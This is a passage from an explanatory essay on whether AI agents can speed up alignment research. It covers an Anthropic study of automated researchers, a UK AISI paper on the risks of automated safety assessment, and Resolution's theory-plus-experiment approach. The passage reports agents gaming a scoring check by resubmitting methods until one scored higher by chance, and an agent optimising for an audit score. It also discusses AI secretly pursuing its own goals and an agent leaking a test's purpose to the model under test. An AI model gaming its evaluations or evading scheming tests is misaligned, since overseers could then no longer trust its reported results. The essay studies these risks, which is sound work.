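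### Can AI agents shorten the horizon itself?

If AI agents could do ten years of research in four, more of it would finish before powerful AI arrives. If the chance of arrival were 25% each year, a project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 6% to 32%. But the progress that speeds up the research may also bring powerful AI closer. If it raised the yearly chance of arrival to 50%, the four-year project would have a 6% chance of finishing in time, about the same as the original ten-year project. Agents help only if they speed up alignment research by more than they shorten the time available.

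*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that AI agents can do some of this research. The Anthropic study, released in August, covered ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy, deception and a tendency to obey disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and got a score on three to five public tests. A separate program disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

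The agents' top-scoring method reduced the fault in all ten cases on a further test the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average.

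The contest favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which noise alone would push up. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips, which is less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

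In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours choosing training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent had been optimising its score on that kind of audit, so the comparison is weak evidence about faults outside the ten.

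This weakens Ruth's backup plan. Sycophancy is one of the ten faults, and the agents could work on it because good tests for it already existed. Hiring committees may keep rewarding papers like hers for some years, but they will be worth less to anyone trying to make AI safe. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out the checking problem, which they class with tasks that are hard to supervise.

### When nobody can mark the work

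In May, three months before Chen's study, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI explained why those tasks might resist automation. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the AI systems is trying to deceive anyone.

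Some of the necessary judgements have no clear standard of success, and people tend to get them wrong. One is how much an experiment on a small model with a planted flaw reveals about a far more capable system. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

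Combining evidence from several papers is also less reliable when they share the same errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in five. Agents that share training data and internal settings are especially likely to share assumptions. Chen and colleagues' safeguards have this weakness, because Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance.

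In most sciences, later experiments expose this kind of error. In alignment, researchers might discover it only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often agents' mistakes would go unnoticed, or whether human researchers would do better. They suggest measuring this by giving agents the notes from completed research projects and comparing the agents' conclusions with the known results.

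Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, now leads Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation. Resolution's answer to undetected errors is to combine theory with experiments, so that a false result has to get past two different checks. Suppose agents produce 1,000 promising results, of which ten are real, and each check lets through all the real ones and a fifth of the false ones. People would have to sort through 208 results to find the ten after one check, but only about 50 after two independent checks.

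Proof checkers like Lean make theory attractive to automate, and AI has become very good at proofs. Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. But Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Their theorems will also describe simplified versions of real AI systems, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

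Ruth's project illustrates how much agents might shorten long-horizon research. Suppose she spends two of its three years developing proposals and running experiments, and colleagues spend the third looking for flaws. If agents did the first part ten times faster, the project would take a little over 14 months. If powerful AI had a 25% chance of arriving each year, the odds of finishing in time would rise from 42% to 71%. Even faster agents would save at most another ten weeks. The remaining year would shrink only if people could trust agents to find the flaws.

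Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to earn that trust. One is to train agents on tasks that people can mark and predict how well the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other is scalable oversight, which is Ruth's checking problem. Funders who expect agents to take over alignment research within a few years have a reason to fund research on her question now, because they will need at least part of the answer before they can rely on the agents' work.
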